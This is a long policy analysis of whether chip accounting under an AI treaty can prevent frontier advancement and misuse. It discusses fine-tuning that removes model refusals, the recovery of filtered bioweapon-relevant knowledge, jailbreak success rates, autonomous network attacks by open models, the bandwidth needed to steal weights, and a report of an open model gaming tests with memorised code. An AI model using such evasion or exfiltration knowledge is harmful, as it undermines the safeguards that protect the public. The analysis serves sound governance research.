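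The third premise therefore holds by a wide margin for the largest training runs. For the more efficient frontier models, it holds only if the developer is in a hurry, needs many chips for research or hides its chips poorly.

### Harmful campaigns on a few chips

Misuse does not always require fine-tuning. Puri (2026), *Small models, big threats*, estimated the compute needed for four harmful campaigns using open models of under 30 billion parameters. Puri based the size of most of the campaigns on real cases, including a network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 messages on Twitter around the Brexit referendum and a 2015 email fraud that cost the company Ubiquiti more than $46 million. The other two campaigns were voice-cloning fraud and the mass production of fake nude images for blackmail.

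Puri broke each campaign into pieces of text, images and audio, and measured what it took to generate each piece on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017. Because details such as message length and model size are uncertain, Puri simulated many combinations. Puri raised the upper estimates tenfold to allow for work the simulation left out, such as researching the victims. Ten V100s would still be enough for any of the four campaigns. They provide about as much computing power as one to three H100s, and Puri found them for sale second-hand for a few thousand dollars.

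The inference formula supports this for the Twitter campaign. At the top of Puri's ranges, generating 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each with a 30-billion-parameter model takes 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. One H100 running at 10 per cent of its peak speed would finish in under two hours.

Puri did not test whether models this small would succeed, and says this is not yet fully proven. Puri cites some evidence that they can at least persuade people. In an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. But a fraudster also needs stolen accounts, contact lists and a way to collect the money, which chips do not provide.

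Puri also argues that regulators could not block such campaigns by lowering compute thresholds, because ordinary work needs more compute than the campaigns do. This does not hold for Puri's lightest examples of ordinary work. By the inference formula, even a small version of the Twitter campaign takes about 10¹⁶ FLOP, a hundred times Puri's upper figure for a day of transcription at a 20-person call centre. But training a typical recommendation engine takes 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, more than the Twitter campaign, so a threshold low enough to stop the campaign would also catch that kind of work.

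### What fine-tuning adds in biology

Since 2025, several teams have measured how much fine-tuning increases the dangerous capabilities of open-weight models. The results that needed the least compute come from models whose developers had tried to keep dangerous knowledge out.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences instead of human language. They trained some on all the available data and others without viral proteins. The filtered models were worse at predicting missing parts of viral proteins and, at larger sizes, the effects of mutations. The team then fine-tuned filtered models on the omitted data and measured how much compute they needed to match the unfiltered ones.

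The most expensive recovery took 1.4 × 10¹⁹ to 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 12 to 20 hours on one H100, and cost $47 to $79. The original model took about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, by the training formula, so undoing the filter took less than 0.5 per cent as much compute as training the model. Larger models needed more compute to recover, and a version with 650 million parameters needed less than a third as much.

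Maiwald and colleagues describe a similar result for a language model with 6.9 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues had filtered dangerous knowledge out of its training data, and found that fine-tuning on up to 305 million tokens restored that knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues put this fine-tuning at about 10 hours on one H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, or $50. The training formula gives 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about nine hours at the speed assumed here, which agrees well with the experiment.

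Both results concern test scores, and predicting viral proteins better is not the same as making a virus. Fine-tuning also needs suitable data. Maiwald and colleagues note that such data may not always be available and that some people lack the skill to use it. These obstacles could stop an attacker who has plenty of computing power, but chip accounting would not make them harder to overcome.

OpenAI studied a much better-funded attacker before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They assumed an adversary with expert staff and a compute budget of at least $1 million but less than $10 million. They did not report how much compute they used themselves. At $4 per H100-hour,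 the price Maiwald and colleagues use, $1 million pays for about 116 chips for 90 days and $10 million pays for about 1,160, both far below the detection floor.

Fine-tuning substantially improved the model's biology scores. Part of the gain came from removing its refusals of harmful requests, which fell to nearly zero with little loss of general ability. The fine-tuned model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model from earlier that year, on all but one of the company's main biology tests. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model, when R1 could also search the web. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

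According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. The finding is about a 2025 model, and Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach the threshold if progress continued.

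Such tests are still a rough guide to real danger. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main methods: automated tests, attempts by experts to draw out harmful behaviour, and trials that measure how much a model helps people. It describes the field as immature, partly because evaluators often keep their methods secret, which makes results hard to check or compare. Most of OpenAI's biology tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

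### Cyber capability and the choice of base model

Fine-tuning helped much less in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking puzzles, but its score on professional-level puzzles rose only slightly, within the margin of error. Neither the original nor the fine-tuned model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original model had not refused the tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too early or managing time badly, which specialised training did little to fix.

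The attacker could also try repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75 per cent of the professional puzzles if it had 367 attempts at each. If each attempt took a million tokens, a model with 100 billion active parameters would need less than nine days on one H100 for each puzzle. Repeated attempts suit an attacker who is privately searching published code for flaws, but on a live system they would be more likely to alert the defenders.

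More generally, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that, within limits, using 100 to 1,000 times more compute for inference can make up for about 100 times less in training. Someone with a weaker model can therefore get closer to a stronger model's performance on a particular task, but the extra compute adds up if they have to repeat the task many times.

A year later, a better model, Kimi K3, achieved more without any fine-tuning. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI / CAISI, July 2026) reports joint tests by the British and American governments' AI evaluation bodies. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, and reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, until then the open-weight model with the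 strongest cyber skills, had averaged step 11. The best closed models averaged 28.5 steps and completed the attack in six or seven of ten attempts.

The testers did not report how many chips they used. With the computing power of one H100, a model with 100 billion active parameters would take a little over two days to process 100 million tokens, and 23 days for all ten attempts. Kimi K3 may have more or fewer active parameters, but the total compute would still be a tiny fraction of the detection floor. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

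The simulation was easier than a real attack because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberate path to the target, and the model started with access to the network. UK AISI / CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once someone has given it access. In a separate test, models wrote code to exploit known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 gained full control of the program in none of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20.

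These results support the second premise, but they also show that, at least in cybersecurity, an attacker gains more from a better base model than from extra chips for fine-tuning. Developers keep releasing better base models. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in October 2026, matched the cyber capabilities of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

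### When misuse needs many chips

Puri concedes that limits on computing power would reduce the danger from drone swarms and mass surveillance, because those harms grow with the number of times a model runs. For other harms, Puri thinks scale is a poor guide to severity. The Twitter campaign was small relative to its possible political effect, and a single design for a dangerous pathogen might need little computing and still be catastrophic.

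Mass surveillance can require enough chips to reach the detection floor. Suppose a government wants a model with 100 billion active parameters to read 10,000 tokens a day from each of 100 million people. If each H100 processes 43 million tokens a day, the government needs about 23,000 of them running continuously. But a model with 10 billion active parameters might be good enough to pick out messages for closer reading, and it would need only about 2,300.

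Only a very large number of automated cyberattacks would require that many chips. An attacker running a 100-billion-parameter model on 10,000 H100s for a month could make about 130,000 attempts of 100 million tokens each. At Kimi K3's success rate of one in ten, about 13,000 of them would succeed. Real networks would be harder to attack than the simulated one, and the attacker would first need a way into each. Even so, an attacker could do a great deal of damage with too few chips for inspectors to find.

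High-volume misuse is therefore an exception to the second premise, but it gives only a limited reason to tighten the tolerance. A criminal group could rent the chips or break into someone else's data centre, and a government could use chips it had declared. The accounts would balance in all these cases. To catch the operation, monitors would have to check what the chips were doing, as they would under Baker and colleagues' proposal, which covers any use of thousands of chips for months.

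## Whether frontier advancement can be separated from misuse

The frontier-only argument depends on *F*, the number of chips needed to advance the frontier, being well above the detection floor. Developers can go beyond the best existing models through a larger pretraining run, heavier post-training, or research that finds better algorithms. Each needs a different number of chips, and anyone running a hidden project would look for the one that needs the fewest.

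### Three ways to advance the frontier

The third premise is most likely to hold for larger pretraining runs. A developer would need about 40,000 H100s to exceed Grok 4's training run, even if it took a year instead of 90 days. Inspectors would probably find a site of that size, although a state that worked hard to hide it might succeed.

Developers judge pretraining by its "loss", which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examine OpenAI's figures for 13 models and find that the models' loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies adopt common limits, based partly on loss, that they would not cross until they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring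 their models.

Kaplan objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an internal Anthropic index that combines several capability tests. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports a larger gap between two OpenAI models with roughly equal loss, GPT-4o at 127 and o3 at 149. The test settings varied, so the exact differences are uncertain. But a limit on pretraining alone would miss this kind of progress, and Kaplan warns that it could push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

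Post-training can need far fewer chips than pretraining. In 2025, Epoch AI examined reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning and related methods to teach a model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI probably used less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pretraining compute to turn it into o1, the company's first reasoning model. This training, together with longer thinking time, raised the model's score on a test of PhD-level science from 48 to 77 per cent. Epoch AI thinks using the same compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

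Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a speculative total of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for o1, so its reasoning training took perhaps 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at most, or about 1,300 H100s for 90 days. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, reinforcement learning used about a fifth of the base model's pretraining compute and raised its score on a mathematics competition from 10 to 71 per cent. By Epoch AI's estimates, this training would occupy about 250 H100s for 90 days. Reinforcement learning generates a great deal of text, which uses chips inefficiently, so both counts could be several times higher, but they would still be below the detection floor.

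Developers have since put much more compute into post-training. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. That pace could not last long, since it would mean at least a 250-fold increase in a year. Kaplan disclosed that most of the 2026 Claude models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training. If post-training accounted for half of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, someone who already had the pretrained weights could repeat the post-training with 16,000 H100s in 90 days, or 4,000 in a year.

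Kaplan attributes the low totals to better algorithms. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that OpenAI also used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

Nobody can say how much compute it takes to find a better algorithm. Researchers can come up with an idea without chips but may need many to test it. *Keeping up with the GPTs* finds that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and that even the smaller Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more for experiments than for final training runs. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under that formula, a hidden team with as much labour as a leading company and a hundredth of its research compute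 would progress at about an eighth of the company's speed. The exponents are assumptions, and the labour can include AI systems, which also need chips.

A team with few chips could also discard a good idea because it tested the idea at too small a scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements bring little or no benefit in small training runs and become valuable only in large ones. Reproducing an advance takes fewer resources than discovering it. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, and several companies produced reasoning models within months of o1, some with several times less training compute.

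### Why a halt at the frontier delays misuse

Frontier advancement and misuse are connected because a dangerous ability usually appears first in one of the most capable models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, from late 2024, therefore argued that regulators should test the models with the largest training runs. The tests of Kimi K3 fit this pattern, since the best closed models got much further through the simulated network attack than any open-weight model.

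The ability then spreads to models that anyone can download. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that open models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. If an agreement stops a new ability from appearing at the frontier, it also keeps that ability out of the open models that would otherwise follow some months later.

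*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concludes that a halt must come before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once a model exists that can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control inference as well as training, which requires more invasive measures. The same is true of a model that can do much of the work of AI research, because it might find algorithms efficient enough to make up for the limits on hardware. Since no one can predict how much training will produce such abilities, Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit. Their ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (about 5 × 10²⁴).

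Frontier-only accounting can therefore reduce future misuse even though it ignores misuse when setting the tolerance. But it can do nothing about abilities that already exist. In cybersecurity, it is already partly too late to prevent misuse this way, because anyone can download Kimi K3.

The definition of frontier advancement also leaves a gap. If the agreement prohibited only building systems more capable than any that exist, open-weight developers could spend the first few months catching up with the best closed model. Abilities that companies had kept on their own servers would then become available to everyone. To prevent this, the parties would need a fixed limit below the frontier or a rule against releasing the weights of models that catch up.

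The most capable model is also not always the one with the largest training run. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Monitors who watched only the largest runs could miss a dangerous ability when it first appears.

### How abilities reach smaller budgets

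*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two consequences of cheaper training. Training gets cheaper because chips deliver more computation per dollar and better algorithms need less computation. The "access effect" is that more people can afford to train a model of a given capability. The "performance effect" is that everyone gets a more capable model for the same spending, so the largest spenders tend to stay ahead while older capabilities spread.

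The performance effect keeps leading developers ahead only while they keep training better models. If they agree to a halt, the frontier stays where it is, and the access effect lets smaller and smaller hidden projects reach it for as long as algorithms improve. The table shows how many H100s would be needed to match, in 90 days, the results of two training runs, assuming that the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year.

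| Training run at the time of the halt | At the halt | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 160,000 | 53,000 | 18,000 | 5,900 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 11,000 | 3,600 | 1,200 |

The number of chips needed to match the larger run would fall below a detection floor of 10,000 H100s after about two and a half years, and the number needed to match the smaller run would do so after little more than a year. A tolerance that was safe when the parties signed would have to shrink each year to stay safe, but it cannot shrink below what inspectors can detect.

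Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the usual rate. They would therefore prohibit research that advances general AI capabilities. They would check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers, which they consider practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Chip accounting could limit the experiments these researchers run, but it couldn't stop them from developing new ideas.

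Anthropic's disclosure has revived this concern. In backslashN's thread, Vladimir Nesov guesses that improvements made in 2026 have already cut the compute needed for a model like Claude Fable 5.0 from 3 × 10²⁶ to about 10²⁶ FLOP. backslashN points out that one proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that monitors could watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. If much smaller clusters are enough, publishing the advances would help people the monitors cannot see. Another commenter infers that a pause could not last as long as Plan A's designers expected.

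The cost of running models has fallen even faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on the PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold drop. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years later.

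These prices depend on competition and profit margins as well as on chips. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new ability. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one that token prices, for equal test performance, fall between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year. Even a 10-fold annual fall would soon put an expensive form of misuse within a small group's budget.

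For the tolerance, though, the compute needed to train a model matters more than the compute needed to run one. Most misuse already needs too few chips for inspectors to find, so reducing that number further does not change what accounting can achieve. If frontier advancement also comes to need too few chips to find, frontier-only accounting can no longer serve its one purpose.

### Three cases near the line

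A small developer without the budget to train a frontier model can try to copy one's abilities through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Strictly, the term refers to using the teacher's internal probabilities for each token, but people also use it for training on the text alone, which is all that an ordinary customer can collect. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude this way.

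Distillation needs little data. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs*, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. By the training formula, using them to train a student with 32 billion parameters takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which eight H100s could finish in three days. The teacher generates the tokens on its provider's chips. MiniMax may have obtained as many as 100 billion tokens from Claude. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on all of them would take about 19 H100s running for 90 days.

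A frontier-only target would not catch this developer, but its supporters can reply that it doesn't need to, because a student model usually remains weaker than its teacher. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5 per cent on the PhD-level science test, while its student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 per cent and the one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 per cent. Epoch AI also warns that distilled models may do well on particular tests without being as good in general. The student may still be capable enough to do harm, but the provider is better placed than a chip inspector to notice a customer collecting billions of tokens.

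Distillation could still help a larger project that aims for the frontier. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that it can reduce the compute needed for broad, near-frontier ability several-fold, though probably not tenfold. With a threefold reduction, a project that needs 32,000 H100s for 90 days would need only about 11,000, close to the detection floor. The developer would still have to do its own reinforcement learning to surpass the teacher model.

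Suppose a state steals a frontier model's weights and runs them. It has trained nothing, so it has not advanced the frontier. Chip accounting that targets only frontier development would not catch the state if it used a small hidden cluster. If it used declared chips, counting them would reveal nothing wrong, however many it used. For ordinary misuse, supporters of a frontier-only target accept this result and rely on protection against theft.

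However, the stolen model could also help with AI research. At the rate used earlier for a model with 100 billion active parameters, 1,000 H100s, a tenth of the number that inspectors can reliably detect, would produce about 43 billion tokens a day. If a research task took 100 million tokens, as much as each attempt at the simulated network attack, the state could run about 430 tasks a day. How much this would speed up its research is uncertain. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI accounted for 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic has probably increased its research compute as well. A hidden team would benefit less from the model if it had too few chips to test the model's ideas.

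The last case is a group that fine-tunes an open-weight model released before the agreement. To teach the model one harmful skill, the group may need only a few chips for a few days. A frontier-only target would not catch this, and neither would a much stricter one. The draft treaty allows anyone to keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites, more than enough for the biology experiments described earlier. The parties cannot recall the released weights, so a halt can at best prevent the release of a more dangerous model for the group to start from.

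If the group had thousands of chips and expert staff, it might instead use heavy reinforcement learning to improve the model's general capabilities. It would first have to catch up, since its open-weight model would start four months behind the frontier. If it then passed the frontier, it would have advanced it without any pretraining. Inspectors' chances of finding the project would depend on how much post-training the improvement took. A project using one-fifth of the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP model would occupy about 6,400 H100s for 90 days, which is below the detection floor.

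### When the third premise holds

The third premise holds for a developer who starts without a strong model, has to discover the necessary methods and wants to finish quickly. Even a developer who copies published methods still has to pretrain the model, which keeps the project above the detection floor if the goal is a Grok 4-scale model within 90 days.

The premise is much weaker for someone who already has a frontier model's weights, because they can skip pretraining and put all their chips into improving the model. The 1,300 H100s estimated for o1 may be too low for a newer model, since reasoning training was new in 2024 and the first gains were unusually large. The developer of a 2026 model would already have made those gains. But even if the next improvement took five times as many chips, the project would need about 6,500 H100s for 90 days and could still escape detection.

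Weight security matters for frontier advancement as well as for misuse. If the weights are secure, *F* may be around 100,000 chips for a 90-day project. A single theft of the weights could reduce it to several thousand, which is below the detection floor and would leave no workable tolerance.

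## Weight security and deployment safeguards as controls on misuse

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can limit misuse in two ways. Weight security keeps other people from stealing a copy of the model, and deployment safeguards limit what customers can do with it. Anthropic tightened both in May 2025, aiming the safeguards mainly at stopping the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

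The fourth premise of the frontier-only argument is that weight security and deployment safeguards, together with domain defences, can handle the misuse that chip accounting misses. The first two depend on each other because the provider's filters don't apply to a stolen copy run on private chips, and even perfect weight security doesn't stop a customer from asking the model for help with an attack.

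### Five levels of weight security

The usual scale for weight security comes from a 2024 report for RAND, an American research organisation. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels (SL) by the attackers a developer should be able to keep out. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, that the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one.

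| Level | Strongest attacker the developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading states' cyber agencies, in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those agencies, in their top-priority operations |

A developer moves up the scale by keeping fewer copies of the weights, letting fewer people and programs read them, and watching what leaves the network. Because the weights are large, limiting outgoing bandwidth gives the security team time to notice a theft. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which a thief could send out in about three hours at one gigabit per second, but would need 13 days to send at 10 megabits per second. Anthropic announced limits on outgoing traffic in 2025, and expected them eventually to make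 theft very difficult even for an intruder who had already taken over much of its system. But a service also needs enough bandwidth to send out its answers. If each H100 produces 500 tokens a second, or about 2 kilobytes, 10,000 of them send about 160 megabits a second, enough to carry the same weights out in under a day. The developer therefore has to limit individual machines as well as the whole site, and guard against insiders who have the authority to lift the limits.

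Laboratories do not publicly rate themselves on RAND's scale. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few might be starting on SL4.

The third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, ASL-3, covers theft by non-state attackers, according to ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, which summarises an earlier version of the company's policy. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the 2026 version keeps ASL-3 protections for all the company's models and requires security against insiders. That version also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and names RAND's SL4.

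SL5 is still years away. The RAND report concluded in 2024 that strong protection against state attackers was not yet possible and would require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists 43 controls that a developer would need and aims for 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff because those take years to plan. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, calls for an American national programme to reach SL5 and warns that AI models will make attackers with few resources more dangerous.

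SL3 would greatly reduce ordinary misuse, because a criminal group that cannot steal the model has to use it as a customer, and the provider can monitor that use. But SL3 does not protect against a state that wants the weights for a hidden frontier project. With stolen weights, the project could need too few chips for inspectors to detect, so the argument for targeting only frontier development depends on levels of security that laboratories have probably not reached.

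Even at SL5, the methods behind a model could still leak. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that these methods are spread across code, documents and people's heads rather than stored in a single file, and an employee can pass some of them on in a short conversation. The recipient would still need chips to use them, but fewer than a developer who had to discover the same methods.

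### How providers limit what customers can do

A provider can limit misuse of its model in several ways. It can train the model to refuse some requests. It can also add filters, often AI models called classifiers, that block requests and answers that look dangerous. By monitoring accounts, the provider can search past conversations for signs of misuse that a single request might not reveal, and ban the customers responsible. Identity checks restrict the strongest models to people the provider has vetted.

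In July 2026, Anthropic explained how the classifiers for its Claude Fable 5 model handle cybersecurity. They are meant to block uses such as writing ransomware and allow uses such as fixing known bugs. Other requests are harder to classify because security specialists hired to break into a company's systems and find weak points would ask for the same help as a criminal. Anthropic blocks this kind of work until it has better ways to give only legitimate users access. It also blocks many lower-risk requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, as a "safety margin", which is wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

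Because harmful requests are rare, a filter with this margin blocks far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 99 per cent of harmful requests but also blocks 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would stop 99 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Identity checks can reduce the number of harmless requests blocked, because the provider can give a vetted security firm a looser filter.

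Anthropic and OpenAI both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anthropic restricted access even more tightly when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, giving the model to trusted defenders through its Project Glasswing programme. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything comparable.

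### How well the safeguards work

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic also tested the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai) released in August 2026. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past those safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was comparing its own product with a competitor's and used simple attacks, so the test is better evidence that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak than that Claude's would stop an expert. In a bug bounty, outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many kinds of harmful request.

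A safeguard that stops every attack in a test may still fail occasionally. If one attempt in 100 succeeded, an attacker who made 300 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. If the attacker lost the account after 10 attempts, the chance would be just under 10 per cent. Account monitoring and identity checks therefore make an imperfect safeguard much more useful, as long as the attacker can't easily open new accounts.

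Government tests of closed models often measure what the models can do without some of their safeguards. In their joint tests of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards of the American models used for comparison, to measure those models' full ability. The results for the American models are therefore closer to what someone with stolen weights could achieve than to what an ordinary customer could.

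Safeguards on Chinese open-weight models vary in quality. CAISI, the American evaluation body, found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with, but might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models.

Filters also cover only the harms their designers anticipated. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers do not cover fraud without malware, and most of the campaigns Puri studied would fall outside them. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some other subjects, but a fraudster could run a small open model instead.

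The value of a safeguard also depends on what other tools attackers can use. Anthropic has proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, and one of its four criteria is how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been serious, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same reasoning, Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, but sees a benefit in letting it find and fix the rest. Each stronger open-weight model therefore reduces what safeguards on closed models can prevent.

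### What happens when the weights are public

Weight security and deployment safeguards both depend on the developer keeping control of the weights. Britain's AISI explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that monitoring, filters and bans only work while the developer controls access. After an open release, the developer cannot add safeguards to every copy or withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. Refusal training remains, but anyone with the weights can often reverse it easily.

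Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, and delayed releasing its weights by two weeks because of its capabilities while selected security partners tried it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Critics told Baptista and Chen that such protections become harder to enforce once people can download and alter the model.

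Irregular later tested the downloadable version of GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks modelled partly on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In separate tests of finding flaws in open-source code, the model drew on memorised code in about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, so those tests may overstate how well it would find flaws in unfamiliar software.

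An attacker needs few chips to run GLM-5.3. Its 320 billion parameters take up 160 gigabytes at four bits each, so it would fit on three H100s. Someone could run several copies and stay below the draft treaty's monitoring threshold of 16 H100s. Each attempt would probably cost little too. AISI estimated that one attempt at the simulated network attack described earlier cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. The closed models with comparable abilities cost about $85 per attempt.

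Openness also benefits users, who can keep their data private and adapt the model to their own work, and researchers, who can study it directly. Z.ai argues that small security teams and open-source developers should not have to depend on a few closed companies for their defence. The model-sharing site Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The same article reports that the White House's voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risk did not cover open models as of August 2026.

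### How many months the controls last

These controls can protect a new ability for roughly as long as it takes for an equally capable open model to be released after a closed one. Researchers estimate this lag by comparing test scores. For each open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high on an index of general capability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, did something similar for Epoch AI with an index of cyber capability. AISI and CAISI used their own tests to match open models with earlier closed ones.

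| Estimate by | Open model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 2 at release, 3 by December 2026 |

CAISI made the highest of these estimates in spring 2026. The latest results are for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public on 4 November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones. Mythos 5 dates from June, so a model of comparable ability became public about five months later. Neither model completed the hardest network.

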